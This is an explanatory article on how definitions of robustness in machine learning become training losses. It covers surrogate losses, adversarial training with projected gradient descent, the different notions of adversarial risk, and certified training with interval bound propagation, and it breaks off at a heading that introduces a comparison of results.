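# Robustness objectives in machine learning: how definitions of robustness become adjustable loss functions, and what each one trains a model to do

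## Losses, risks and what a training objective selects

In machine learning, a model is robust if it keeps working when its data change, for example when someone tampers with an image, a hospital buys a new scanner, or some of the training labels turn out to be wrong. Researchers have defined robustness precisely in several ways, and most of these definitions can be used to train models. A *robustness objective* is a training loss that encodes one such definition, usually with an adjustable parameter that sets how much robustness the designer asks for. Two objectives called "robust" can produce very different models from the same data, and sometimes a new objective produces the same model as the one it replaced. Both results follow from how training works in general.

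A *model* is a function f that takes an input x, such as an image, and returns a prediction of its label y, such as "cat". The function contains adjustable numbers, its parameters. A *loss* ℓ(f(x), y) scores one prediction against one correct label, and worse predictions get higher scores. The *risk* of a model is its average loss over the whole distribution from which inputs and labels come:

R(f) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)]

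In practice, we can't compute this average because we don't know the distribution. Training therefore adjusts the parameters to minimise the empirical risk, which is the average loss over the n available examples. This is called *empirical risk minimisation*. Duarte, Seljak and Terao (2025), in *Machine Learning*, illustrate it with an example from particle physics, in which the model has to tell whether an electron or a proton left the energy that a detector recorded. A simulator supplies labelled examples, a neural network returns a number for each, and gradient descent changes the parameters in small steps, each in the direction that lowers the average loss. A threshold then turns the network's number into a decision.

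The *population minimiser* is the model that would minimise the objective given unlimited data, and is what the objective "optimises for". A trained model can fall short of it without any flaw in the objective, because there were too few examples, the network was too small or the optimiser stopped at a poor solution. Duarte and colleagues note that researchers often start from a property they want the minimiser to have and design a loss that yields it. Several losses can have the same minimiser.

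### The error count and its stand-ins

The obvious loss for classification is the *0-1 loss*, which is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. Its risk is the error rate. Gradient descent cannot minimise it, because a tiny change to a parameter usually changes no predictions. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (2025) points out that the derivative of the error count is zero wherever it exists. Minimising the error count directly is NP-hard even for linear prediction rules, according to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), so no efficient general method is known, with or without gradients.

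Training therefore minimises a *surrogate loss*, a smoother function used in place of the error count. The most common is *cross-entropy*. The model returns a probability for each class, and the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability for the correct class. The loss is 0.105 when that probability is 0.9, 0.693 when it is 0.5, and 2.303 when a confident mistake leaves it at only 0.1.

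Replacing the 0-1 loss with cross-entropy changes what the model is trained to predict. Suppose that 70% of the inputs that look exactly like x have label 1 and the rest have label 0. Under the 0-1 loss, the best prediction is 1, with an error rate of 30%, and any stated probability above one half is as good as any other. Under cross-entropy, a stated probability q has an average loss of −0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q). This is lowest where its slope is zero, which happens when 0.7/q = 0.3/(1 − q), or q = 0.7. The average loss there is 0.611, compared with 0.765 for an overconfident q of 0.9. In general, the population minimiser of cross-entropy is the true class probability. Squared error on labels coded 0 and 1 has the same minimiser, because the mean of such a label is the probability of a 1.

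In this example, minimizing the surrogate instead of the 0-1 loss sacrifices nothing, because thresholding the true probability at one half gives the best 0-1 decision. With labels coded −1 and +1, many surrogates depend only on the margin, the product of the label and the model's score. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* cites the known result that, for convex losses of this kind, driving the surrogate risk to its minimum also drives the error rate to its minimum for every data distribution if and only if the loss has a negative slope at margin zero. The logistic loss meets this criterion, with a slope of −1/2 there. But the criterion assumes a search over all possible functions. Zhong (2025), in *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory*, objects that real training searches a restricted family, such as linear models or networks of a given size, and derives guarantees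 that depend on the family.

### One data set, three best predictions

The effect of the loss is easiest to see in a model whose only parameter is c, the number it predicts for every input. Suppose the target values are 0, 0, 0, 1 and 9.

| Prediction c | Mean squared error | Mean absolute error | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (median) | 16.4 | **2.0** | 9 |
| 2 (mean) | **12.4** | 2.8 | 7 |
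| 4.5 (midrange) | 18.65 | 4.3 | **4.5** |

Minimizing squared error selects the mean, because the slope of the average squared error is zero where the overshoots and undershoots cancel. Minimizing absolute error selects the median. With five distinct values, for example, a small step up from the median moves closer to two values and farther from three, so the average error rises. Minimizing the largest error selects the midrange, halfway between the lowest and highest values, because any step away from it increases the distance to one of them. *Extreme residuals in regression model. Minimax approach* (2015) proves that the midrange is optimal for any set of numbers and that the largest error there is half the range.

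If the 9 is changed to 99, the median stays at 0, while the mean rises to 20 and the midrange to 49.5. The median is the robust choice for someone who suspects the 99 is a typing error, but the midrange suits someone who must never be far off on any point, including the 99. DSC 40A, a data science course at the University of California, San Diego, lists the midrange as not robust to outliers but recommends it to anyone who wants to stay close to every data point. Both resistance to outliers and closeness to every point are reasonable meanings of robustness, but the first keeps the estimate near most of the data and the second moves it toward the outlier.

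The same thing happens when people compare finished models. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, simulated 100,000 daily forecasts of a volatile asset price. A "statistician" knew the process that generated the prices and forecast its true conditional mean. An "optimist" always forecast 5 and a "pessimist" always forecast 0.05. The statistician had the lowest squared error, 5.07 against 7.61 for the pessimist and 22.73 for the optimist. But the pessimist had the lowest absolute error, 0.96 against the statistician's 0.97, and the optimist had the lowest relative error, which is the absolute error divided by the forecast. The statistician lost on these two scores because the mean is not the forecast that minimizes their expected value. A fourth forecaster, who had the same knowledge as the statistician but tailored each forecast to the score in use, cut the absolute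 error to 0.86. When people rank robust models by a measure that none of them was trained for, a low rank may likewise reflect the choice of measure rather than a lack of skill.

### Adjustable families

Median, mean and midrange are three points on one line. Replace the squared error by |y − c| raised to a power p, and the best constant for the five original values moves as p grows:

| p | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 10 | p → ∞ |
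|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best c | 0 | 0.98 | 2 | 3.15 | 3.60 | 4.22 | 4.5 |

This is an *adjustable family*, a single formula whose parameter moves the minimiser continuously between two named endpoints. Here it moves from the median to the midrange, passing through the mean. It moves unevenly, since increasing p from 1 to 2 shifts it by 2, while increasing p beyond 10 shifts it by less than 0.3 in total.

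In *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) want a family of objectives to provide a smooth path between its endpoints, have a parameter that users can interpret, and be possible to minimise with a reasonable amount of computation. In the p-th power family, p is hard to interpret. An engineer may know that a sensor drifts by up to 2%, or that about one label in twenty is wrong, but neither fact determines whether p should be 3 or 4.

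### Robustness of something to something

Everyday language treats robustness as a property of a single thing, as in "a robust coffee machine". Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, argue that in machine learning this leaves out most of the content. On their account a *target* is robust to a *modifier*, within a *domain* of changes and up to a *tolerance*. Formally, a target T is robust to a modifier M if, for every value m in the domain,

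d(T, T | do(M = m)) ≤ α

where d measures how far the target has moved, α is the tolerance, and "do" means that someone sets M to m instead of merely observing it there. For a model that detects COVID-19 in chest X-rays, the target might be its accuracy, the modifier the make of scanner, the domain the scanners in use at a group of hospitals, and the tolerance a loss of two percentage points. Change any of the four and the verdict on the same model can change.

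The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of robustness but gives no metrics or thresholds for it. In *Lost in Vagueness*, Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) show that even a more careful definition, stable performance under small changes to the input, leaves open which changes matter, which aspects of performance must hold steady, and how steady they must be.

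Under Freiesleben and Grote's definition, a finished model is either robust or not. Training requires a number for every candidate model, so anyone turning a definition into a loss has to settle four questions.

Definitions of robustness differ in what they allow to vary. The input may vary, as when an image is noisy, or the label, as when annotators make mistakes. The weight of each example may vary, as when one group of patients will be more common in use than in the training data. The whole distribution can also vary within an *ambiguity set*, a set of distributions near a reference.

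*How far?* The answer is usually a radius or a fraction. In many families, setting it to zero gives back ordinary training.

A robustness objective also depends on how the outcomes are combined. The words "for every value" in the formula above mean that it uses the worst case, but a designer can choose another rule. Suppose a model's losses on five altered copies of one photograph are 0, 0, 0, 1 and 9. The average is 2, the 80% quantile is 1 (four of the five losses are no higher), the worst case is 9 and the best case is 0. The best case is useful when the data themselves are suspect and the designer wants the most favourable reading of them, although it sounds perverse as a safety criterion. Tibo, Jaeger and Larsen (2020) make the choice of rule explicit in *A general framework for defining and optimizing robustness*. They compute the share of random perturbations under which a classifier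 keeps its answer, then apply a function chosen by the designer to that share. If the classifier keeps its answer on 99% of perturbations, one such function gives 0.99, and another, which gives 0 for any share below 100%, gives 0.

*Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (2026) separates three notions of failure. A prediction-change failure occurs when the model's answer on the altered input differs from its answer on the original. A corrupted-instance failure occurs when the answer on the altered input differs from the original's true label, and an error-region failure occurs when it differs from the altered input's own true label. If a model reads a handwritten 3 as an 8 both before and after a harmless smudge, it has no prediction-change failure but fails on the other two counts. If a model reads the 3 correctly and then answers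 8 once someone has redrawn the figure into a real 8, it has a prediction-change failure and a corrupted-instance failure, but no error-region failure. A classifier that gives every input the same label never has a prediction-change failure, so a useless model can be perfectly robust under that notion. Tibo and colleagues accept this consequence and treat robustness as separate from accuracy.

These questions overlap with the three axes along which *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (Hanselle, Margraf and colleagues, 2026) arranges existing methods: the reference distribution, the ambiguity set and the rule for resolving it.

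### Perturbation sets, norms and the radius epsilon

When the input is what varies, the answers to the first two questions define a *perturbation set*, the set of changes the designer requires the model to withstand. It can be a list of word substitutions or a range of rotations. Most often it is a ball, which contains every change δ whose size is at most a radius ε (epsilon). Three definitions of size are common. The l∞ norm is the largest absolute change to any coordinate, the l2 norm is ordinary straight-line length, and the l1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes. For δ = (0.03, −0.04, 0), these norms are 0.04, 0.05 and 0.07. With ε = 0.05, this change lies inside the l∞ ball, on the edge of the l2 ball and outside the l1 ball.

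The gap between the norms becomes very large in images. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, each between 0 and 1. Shifting all of them by 8/255, about 0.031, is hard for a person to see. This shift has an l∞ norm of 0.031, an l2 norm of 1.74 and an l1 norm of 96.4. Changing a single number from 0 to 1 gives a norm of 1 in all three cases. An l∞ ball of radius 8/255 therefore contains the small shift but excludes the single-number change, while an l1 ball of radius 1 does the reverse. Adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs altered by an attack, can use either ball, but training with one gives the model no examples of the other kind of change.

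Choosing a radius ε also assumes that the true label stays the same throughout the ball. If ε is large enough to turn a 3 into an 8, a model that keeps answering "3" throughout the ball is wrong on part of it. Tibo and colleagues account for such label changes in a lower bound on accuracy under random perturbations. If a classifier is right on 95% of ordinary inputs, and perturbation changes the true label in 1% of cases and the classifier's answer in 4%, then its accuracy on perturbed inputs is at least 95 − 1 − 4 = 90%.

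## Worst-case loss over a set of input changes

Once a designer has fixed a perturbation set, the strictest way to combine the losses over it is to keep only the largest. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, built a training objective on that rule:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of ℓ(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here θ is the model's parameters, S is the perturbation set and y is the label of the unaltered input x. The inner maximisation is an attack, which searches for the permitted change to one example that most increases the current model's loss. The outer minimisation is training, which adjusts the parameters to make these largest losses small on average.

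If the largest cross-entropy loss over S is below ln 2 (about 0.693), no permitted change can alter the model's decision. A loss below ln 2 means that the model gives the correct class a probability above one half, so it chooses the correct class at every point of S.

### Which label the prediction has to match

The min-max objective compares the prediction on the altered input with the original input's label, so it penalises corrupted-instance failures. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) distinguishes these from the two other kinds described earlier: prediction change, which compares the prediction on the altered input with the prediction on the original, and error region, which compares it with the altered input's own true label. For each kind, the risk is the probability that an attacker can cause such a failure somewhere in the ball around a randomly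 drawn input. The min-max objective minimises a smooth version of the corrupted-instance risk.

A one-dimensional example shows how much the three can differ. Inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1, the true label is positive for inputs of 0 or more, and an attacker can move any input by up to 0.1.

| Classifier | Prediction change | Corrupted instance | Error region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always positive | 0% | 50% | 55% |
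| Positive from 0 (the truth) | 10% | 10% | 0% |
| Positive from −0.1 | 10% | 10% | 15% |

The point x = 0.05 is positive but lies close to the true boundary. If an attacker moves it to −0.05, the true classifier's prediction changes to "negative". This prediction is correct for the new point but counts as a failure under the prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions. The classifier with its threshold at −0.1 predicts "positive" throughout the ball, so it passes those two tests at this point. It fails the error-region test because the true label at −0.05 is negative.

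The corrupted-instance risk is 10% for both the true classifier and the shifted one, as it is for every threshold between −0.1 and 0.1. If inputs are denser on the negative side, moving the threshold from its true value of 0 to 0.1 minimises this risk.

*On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2019) gives a more extreme example, in which the label depends on whether the number of ones among certain bits is odd or even. Flipping any one of those bits changes the true label, so the true function has a corrupted-instance risk of 100% against an attacker who can flip one bit. When the radius is so large that the ball covers the whole input space, a constant function minimises the corrupted-instance risk, while the true labelling still minimises the error-region risk, according to *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023).

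The definitions can also give different measures of a model's robustness. Diochnos and colleagues study rules that answer "yes" only when every bit on a list is 1, with inputs drawn uniformly at random. If a learned rule lists 20 bits, an attacker must flip 10 bits on average to change its answer. But if the true rule lists only 3 bits, the attacker needs at most 4 flips to reach an input that the learned rule gets wrong, so measuring prediction change overstates the learned rule's robustness by more than a factor of two.

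The three definitions agree when the classifier is right on every original input and the true label never changes inside the ball around any of them. The second condition nearly holds for photographs when the radius is small, which is why much of the literature treats the definitions as interchangeable.

Diochnos and colleagues recommend the error-region definition, and so do Gourdeau and colleagues. It is hard to train on because it requires the true label of every altered input, whereas the corrupted-instance definition needs only the labels already in the data set. The data may not determine the missing labels. Gourdeau and colleagues describe inputs whose first two bits always agree, with a label equal to one of them. A learner can't tell from any sample which bit sets the label, and a model that uses either bit is perfectly accurate on unaltered inputs. Once an attacker flips one of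 the two bits, the two possible rules give different labels, so any learner has an error-region risk of at least 50% under one of them.

### Linear models: a norm becomes a penalty

For a linear classifier, the inner maximisation has an exact solution. Let the score be w·x + b and the label y be +1 or −1. The margin, y(w·x + b), is positive when the classifier is right. Changing the input by δ adds y(w·δ) to the margin, so the attacker chooses the δ of size at most ε that makes y(w·δ) most negative.

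Under the l∞ norm, the attacker can move every coordinate by ε, and does best by moving each one against the sign of its weight. This costs the margin ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Under the l1 norm, the coordinates share one budget, and the attacker spends all of it on the coordinate with the largest weight. Under the l2 norm, the best change points straight against w. In each case

worst margin = clean margin − ε‖w‖\*

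where ‖w‖\* is the *dual norm*, the largest value of w·u over all u of size at most 1. The l1 and l∞ norms are each other's duals, and the l2 norm is its own. For w = (3, 4), a positive example and ε = 0.1:

| Norm that limits the attacker | Worst change | Dual norm of w | Penalty for w = (3, 4) | Penalty for w = (5, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l∞ | (−0.1, −0.1) | 3 + 4 = 7 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| l2 | (−0.06, −0.08) | 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
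| l1 | (0, −0.1) | 4 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

Choosing a norm for the attacker thus amounts to choosing a regulariser, a term that discourages large weights. The last column, for a second weight vector of the same length, shows which weights each regulariser favours. Defending against l∞ changes favours (5, 0), which concentrates the weight on one feature, while defending against l1 changes favours (3, 4), which spreads it out. Defending against l2 changes favours neither. A closely related penalty appears when the whole data distribution may shift within a Wasserstein ball.

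Ordinary regularisation adds a weight penalty to the loss that is the same size whatever the data, but here the penalty reduces the margin before the loss is computed, so it matters most for examples near the boundary. With the logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−margin)), a penalty of 0.7 raises the loss from 0.313 to 0.554 at a clean margin of 1, but only from 0.007 to 0.013 at a clean margin of 5.

The formula also shows why changes too small to see can make an accurate classifier fail. Suppose a linear classifier has 3,072 weights of size 0.01, one for each value in a 32-by-32 colour image. An l∞ change of 8/255 can cut its margin by 0.96, because the small effects of changing every value add up. An l2 change of the same radius can cut it by less than 0.02.

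### Where the best threshold moves

The population minimiser can also be written exactly in a simple case. Suppose 10% of patients have a disease. Their test scores are normally distributed with mean +2, other patients' scores are normally distributed with mean −2, and both distributions have variance 1. The classifier calls a patient positive when the score exceeds a threshold c. An attacker or a badly calibrated instrument can shift any score by up to ε = 1.

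In the worst case every positive score moves down by ε and every negative score moves up by ε. Facing this attacker is therefore the same as classifying unaltered scores whose means are m and −m, with m = 2 − ε. At the best threshold a small move in either direction gains nothing, so the two weighted densities are equal:

0.1 · exp(−(c − m)²/2) = 0.9 · exp(−(c + m)²/2)

Taking logarithms and cancelling the squares gives 2cm = ln 9, so c = ln 9 / (2m). Since ln 9 is about 2.197, the best threshold is 0.55 without an attacker and 1.10 with ε = 1.

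| Radius ε | Best threshold | Error on unaltered scores | Worst-case error at this ε | Positives missed, unaltered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.55 | 1.22% | 1.22% | 7.3% |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 1.31% | 3.37% | 10.2% |
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.92% | 7.01% | 18.4% |
| 1.5 | 2.20 | 5.78% | 9.87% | 57.8% |

With ε = 1, the old threshold of 0.55 gives a worst-case error of 8.72%. Moving the threshold to 1.10 lowers this to 7.01% but raises the ordinary error from 1.22% to 1.92%.

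Under attack, moving the threshold cuts the share of healthy patients misclassified from 6.1% to 1.8%, but raises the share of sick patients missed from 33% to 54%. The average error still falls because there are nine times as many healthy patients. The objective therefore selects this classifier, though few hospitals would want it. As ε approaches 2, the threshold goes to infinity and the classifier labels everyone healthy, for an error of 10%.

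In *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2020) prove that this threshold is optimal among all classifiers, so even a deep network with unlimited data could not do better. Their theorem covers any number of dimensions under an l2 attacker. It also shows that class imbalance causes the conflict in this setting. When the classes are equally common, ln 9 becomes ln 1 = 0, and the same threshold is best for every ε below 2.

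With three classes, the classifier with the lowest worst-case error may never predict one of them. Dobriban and colleagues give an example with classes at −μ, 0 and μ, and shares of 35%, 30% and 35%. The classifier that minimises ordinary error assigns an interval around zero to the middle class, but one that never predicts the middle class has a lower worst-case error. Dropping the class leaves one fewer boundary region where an attacker could change the answer, which can reduce worst-case error by more than misclassifying the middle 30% of cases increases it. A tiny change in the radius can switch the optimal classifier between predicting three classes and predicting two. This can't happen with ordinary error, because the best prediction at each point depends only on the class probabilities there.

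### Projected gradient descent

Bertsimas, Boix and colleagues (2021) note in *Robust Upper Bounds for Adversarial Training* that no closed-form solution of the inner maximisation is known for neural networks. Treating the loss as linear around x gives an estimated increase of ε times the dual norm of the gradient. They warn that the loss is usually so curved that this estimate is very inaccurate.

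Mądry and colleagues search for the maximum in small steps instead. Their method, *projected gradient descent* (PGD), works as follows for an l∞ ball:

1. Start from a random point in the ball around the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. Its sign shows, for each pixel value, whether raising or lowering that value increases the loss.
3. Move every pixel value by a fixed step α in the direction that increases the loss.
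4. Return any value that has left the ball to the nearest permitted value. This is the projection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times, then train on the resulting image with its original label.

The method increases the loss, and the "descent" in its name refers to descent on the negative loss. Step 3 uses only the sign of the gradient because the worst l∞ change to a linear function's input moves every coordinate by the full amount allowed.

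For CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of size 2 and a radius of 8, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 255. A value that was originally 100 can therefore end anywhere from 92 to 108. If it starts at 95 and the gradient stays positive, the first six steps raise it to 107. The seventh takes it to 109, and the projection returns it to 108.

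Training then updates the parameters as if the altered image were an ordinary example. Danskin's theorem justifies this when the loss is smooth and the search finds the exact worst-case input. Under those conditions, the gradient of the loss at that input gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss, even though the worst-case input changes as the parameters do. Common networks are not smooth everywhere, and PGD finds only an approximate maximum, so Mądry and colleagues rely on experiments, in which the loss on attacked training images fell steadily. The search requires a lot of computation. In *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025), a comparison of ways to adapt pretrained image models, training with ten attack steps per image took about ten times as much computation.

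Training against a strong attack can still produce a poor model. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against PGD, some predicted one fixed class for every input, although the same networks learned to classify well with ordinary training. Too little data can also prevent a model from becoming robust. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (Prach and Lampert, 2024) constructs problems in which one tiny feature reveals the label and many large features determine it through an arbitrary rule. A learner can reach perfect ordinary accuracy using only the tiny feature, but an attacker can erase that feature, and learning the rule for the large ones takes exponentially many examples. For any given number of examples, there are problems of this kind on which a perfectly robust classifier exists but every learning algorithm averages less than 51% worst-case accuracy.

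### Why an attack gives only a lower bound

Whatever input an attack returns, its loss cannot exceed the largest loss in the ball, because that input is itself a member of the ball. The attack therefore gives a lower bound on the worst-case loss, and accuracy under attack is an upper bound on worst-case accuracy. A stronger search can only move the estimate in the unfavourable direction. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network shows the effect:

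| Attack on the trained network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
| One gradient step | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% |

These figures give an upper bound of 45.8% on the network's worst-case accuracy, but no lower bound. Prach and Lampert point out that computing the exact value is NP-hard in general, and that adversarial training cannot guarantee that no successful attack exists. A guarantee requires a lower bound, such as certified accuracy.

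Mądry and colleagues argued for trusting PGD anyway. They restarted it from 100,000 random points for each of several images, and it ended at many different points with nearly equal losses. They conjectured that no gradient-based attack would do much better. The experiment is good evidence that gradient searches reach similar losses, but weaker evidence that those losses are close to the true maximum, because all the searches could miss an isolated peak, as Mądry and colleagues acknowledge.

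Later attacks allow a partial check. AutoAttack, a fixed sequence of four attacks, is the standard test used by the public ranking RobustBench. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, compared it with a large pool of attacks that look for the smallest successful change to each image. They scored each method by the share of the pool's total reduction in accuracy, summed over all radii, that it achieved on its own. On 13 models not used to design their own attack combinations, AutoAttack scored between 98.3% and 99.7% for l∞ changes, but as low as 93.7% for l2 changes. For l∞, the standard test therefore misses little that other known attacks find. The pool also gives only a lower bound on the worst case, so it remains unknown how much all of these attacks miss together.

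The gap matters more in training than in testing. Training lowers the loss on attacked inputs, which can fall either because the model becomes more robust or because the attack becomes less effective against it. Mądry and colleagues saw the second outcome when they trained with a one-step attack at a large radius. The networks fitted the narrow set of images that the attack produced, did poorly on ordinary images and had no robustness to PGD.

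### Other radii and other norms

A model's worst-case loss is no higher at smaller radii than at the radius used in training, since the smaller ball lies inside the larger one. At larger radii its accuracy can collapse. Mądry and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits with an l∞ radius of 0.3, for pixel values between 0 and 1, and its accuracy dropped sharply just beyond 0.3.

Model rankings also depend on the radius. Scionis and colleagues tested 20 robust models on CIFAR-10 and ten on ImageNet, a much larger photograph dataset. When they varied the l2 radius, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved at least five places in the ranking. When they varied the l∞ radius, all ten ImageNet models moved at least two. They propose ranking models by the area under the curve of accuracy against radius, which removes the need to pick one radius. This measure weights every radius equally up to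 the point where the best available defence fails, so a designer who expects only small changes may prefer a different weighting.

Robustness within an l∞ ball guarantees very little robustness in other norms. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) states that, in d dimensions, the l2 norm of a change lies between its l∞ norm and √d times its l∞ norm. Similarly, the l1 norm lies between the l2 norm and √d times the l2 norm. The largest l2 ball inside an l∞ ball of radius 8/255 therefore also has radius 8/255, or 0.031. The usual l2 test on CIFAR-10 has a radius of 0.5, 16 times that radius, and the usual l1 test has a radius of 12, over 380 times that radius. Any robustness at those radii has to come from what the network happened to learn.

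In experiments, some of this robustness carries over to other kinds of input change. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* adapted 40 pretrained networks with two robust losses, always using l∞ changes of at most 4/255. It then tested the resulting models on l∞, l2 and l1 attacks, common corruptions such as blur and snow, and unaltered images. Averaged over pairs of these five conditions, the rank correlation across models was 0.795, where 1 would mean identical rankings. It was higher among large networks (0.850) than among small ones (0.611). The best model under l∞ attacks will therefore usually be one of the better models under the other conditions too. Part of the correlation probably arises because stronger pretrained networks tend to do better at everything, including unaltered images.

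Accuracy can fall a long way even when rankings correlate. *Auto-ART* (2026), which presents an automated testing system, examined ten models from RobustBench under several norms. Their accuracy was 12.3 percentage points lower when averaged over the norms than under l∞ attacks alone, and 23.5 points lower under whichever norm was worst. Models trained against l∞ changes were consistently weakest against l1 attacks. This fits the linear case, in which defending against l∞ changes favours concentrating weight on a few features, which an l1 attacker can then target. Real networks are far from linear, so the resemblance is suggestive at best.

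A designer who needs protection under several norms can put all the balls into the perturbation set and train on the worst change found in any of them. The matching measure is *union accuracy*, the share of images that a model classifies correctly under every attack. *S2O* (2026) notes that it can never exceed the accuracy under the norm where the model is least accurate. Union accuracy also depends on the radius chosen for each norm, so results from tests with different radii cannot be compared. For example, *S2O* reports union accuracy on CIFAR-10 for two settings, one with an l∞ radius of 2/255 and an l2 radius of 0.5, the other with 8/255 and 1.5, both with an l1 radius of 12.

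## Training on lower and upper bounds of the worst-case loss

An attack gives a lower bound on the worst-case loss. *Certified training* instead minimizes an upper bound, which is computed by a *verifier*, a program that proves limits on a network's outputs. *Certified accuracy* is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves that no permitted change to the input alters the predicted class.

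### Why the exact value is out of reach

Most networks in this field consist of ReLU neurons, which compute a weighted sum and output it if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Take a network with two inputs and two such neurons:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

margin = 5h₁ − 5h₂ − 1

The input is (0.6, 0.4), and an attacker can change each coordinate by up to ε = 0.2. Without an attack, the neurons output 1 and 0.2, so the margin is 3.

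A ReLU neuron is linear as long as its sum keeps the same sign. The first sum stays positive throughout the ball, but the second ranges from −0.2 to 0.6. Where the second sum is positive, the margin simplifies to 10x₂ − 1, whose minimum is 1, at x₂ = 0.2. Where it is negative, h₂ is 0 and the margin is at least 3. The worst margin is therefore 1, so the network is robust at this input.

Each additional neuron whose sum can take either sign may double the number of cases, so 20 such neurons can produce 1,048,576 cases. *Complete* verifiers search the cases by branch and bound, splitting on one neuron at a time and dropping a branch once a quickly computed bound settles it. In *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023) gave such a verifier up to 30 minutes per image. The first layer of their network alone has 65,536 neurons on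 a CIFAR-10 image. Training requires an answer for every image on every pass through the data, so it has to use a bound that is faster to compute.

### Interval bound propagation

The cheapest common verifier is *interval bound propagation* (IBP), which costs about as much as two ordinary evaluations of the network. It carries a lowest and a highest possible value through the layers:

1. The inputs lie between 0.4 and 0.8 (x₁) and between 0.2 and 0.6 (x₂).
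2. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies between 0.6 and 1.4, and x₁ − x₂ between −0.2 and 0.6.
3. After the ReLU, h₁ lies between 0.6 and 1.4, and h₂ between 0 and 0.6.
4. The margin is at least 5 × 0.6 − 5 × 0.6 − 1 = −1, from the lowest h₁ and the highest h₂.

The bound is valid but loose. The lowest h₁ requires x₁ = 0.4 and the highest h₂ requires x₁ = 0.8, yet IBP combines them as if both could happen at once. The logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−margin)), shows what this costs:

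| Quantity | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered input | 3 | 0.049 |
| Attack that stops halfway, at (0.6, 0.3) | 2 | 0.127 |
| Exact worst case, at (0.6, 0.2) | 1 | 0.313 |
| IBP bound | −1 | 1.313 |

The exact worst-case loss is below ln 2 (0.693), which guarantees a right answer, but the IBP bound is above ln 2, so the bound alone doesn't guarantee one. With more than two classes, IBP bounds the margin over each wrong class separately, and the *verified loss* is the cross-entropy computed from those bounds.

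The verified loss depends on how a network computes its margin as well as on the margin itself. A second network has a single neuron, h = ReLU(x₂), and the margin 10h − 1. At the same input, it has the same margin of 3 and worst margin of 1 as the first network, but IBP finds its worst margin exactly. The worst-case loss is 0.313 for both networks, while the verified loss is 1.313 for the first and 0.313 for the second. Training on the verified loss therefore favours networks whose worst margin IBP can bound tightly. This restricts what the networks can learn, and they tend to make more mistakes on unaltered inputs.

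Adversarial training can produce networks that resist attacks but are hard to verify. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) reports on a CIFAR-10 network trained against ten-step PGD at a radius of 2/255. It reached 88.2% standard accuracy and 73.3% under AutoAttack, but a complete verifier could certify only 1.2% of the first 500 test images. The network may well be robust on many of the others, but the verifier could not prove this in reasonable time.

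### Mixing the two bounds

De Palma, Bunel and colleagues proposed tuning the objective between these extremes. Write ℓ_adv for the loss at the input an attack found and ℓ_ver for the verified loss. They call a family of losses ℓ_α *expressive* if

- ℓ_α lies between ℓ_adv and ℓ_ver for every α from 0 to 1;
- ℓ_α is continuous and increasing in α;
- ℓ_0 = ℓ_adv and ℓ_1 = ℓ_ver.

The parameter α is the *over-approximation coefficient*. Four losses fit the definition:

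- **CC-IBP** mixes the margins and then computes the loss: ℓ((1 − α) · attacked margins + α · IBP margins).
- **MTL-IBP** mixes the losses: (1 − α) ℓ_adv + α ℓ_ver.
- **Exp-IBP** mixes the logarithms of the losses, which gives ℓ_adv^(1−α) · ℓ_ver^α.
- **SABR**, an earlier method, runs IBP on a smaller box of radius αε, placed inside the ball as close to the attacked input as it will fit.

If the attack on the two-neuron network finds the exact worst case, the first three losses are:

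| α | Exp-IBP | CC-IBP | MTL-IBP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.313 | 0.313 | 0.313 |
| 0.1 | 0.362 | 0.371 | 0.413 |
| 0.5 | 0.641 | 0.693 | 0.813 |
| 1 | 1.313 | 1.313 | 1.313 |

SABR happens to equal CC-IBP here at every α, which is not true of networks in general.

De Palma and colleagues prove that MTL-IBP is never lower than Exp-IBP, and never lower than CC-IBP when the underlying loss is convex, as cross-entropy is. With two classes, Exp-IBP is never higher than CC-IBP, but with three it can be. For example, if an attack leaves margins of 0 and 5 over two wrong classes and IBP bounds them at 0 and −1, then at α = 0.5 CC-IBP is 0.76, Exp-IBP is 1.04 and MTL-IBP is 1.12. CC-IBP is low because it averages the margins, and the average of 5 and −1 is 2, which adds little to the loss. MTL-IBP averages the losses instead, so half of the higher loss from the IBP bounds remains, and training pushes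 the network harder to be verifiable.

### Accuracy on CIFAR-10 and the effect of α

De Palma and colleagues compared their three losses with the best published results for plain IBP, which corresponds to α = 1:

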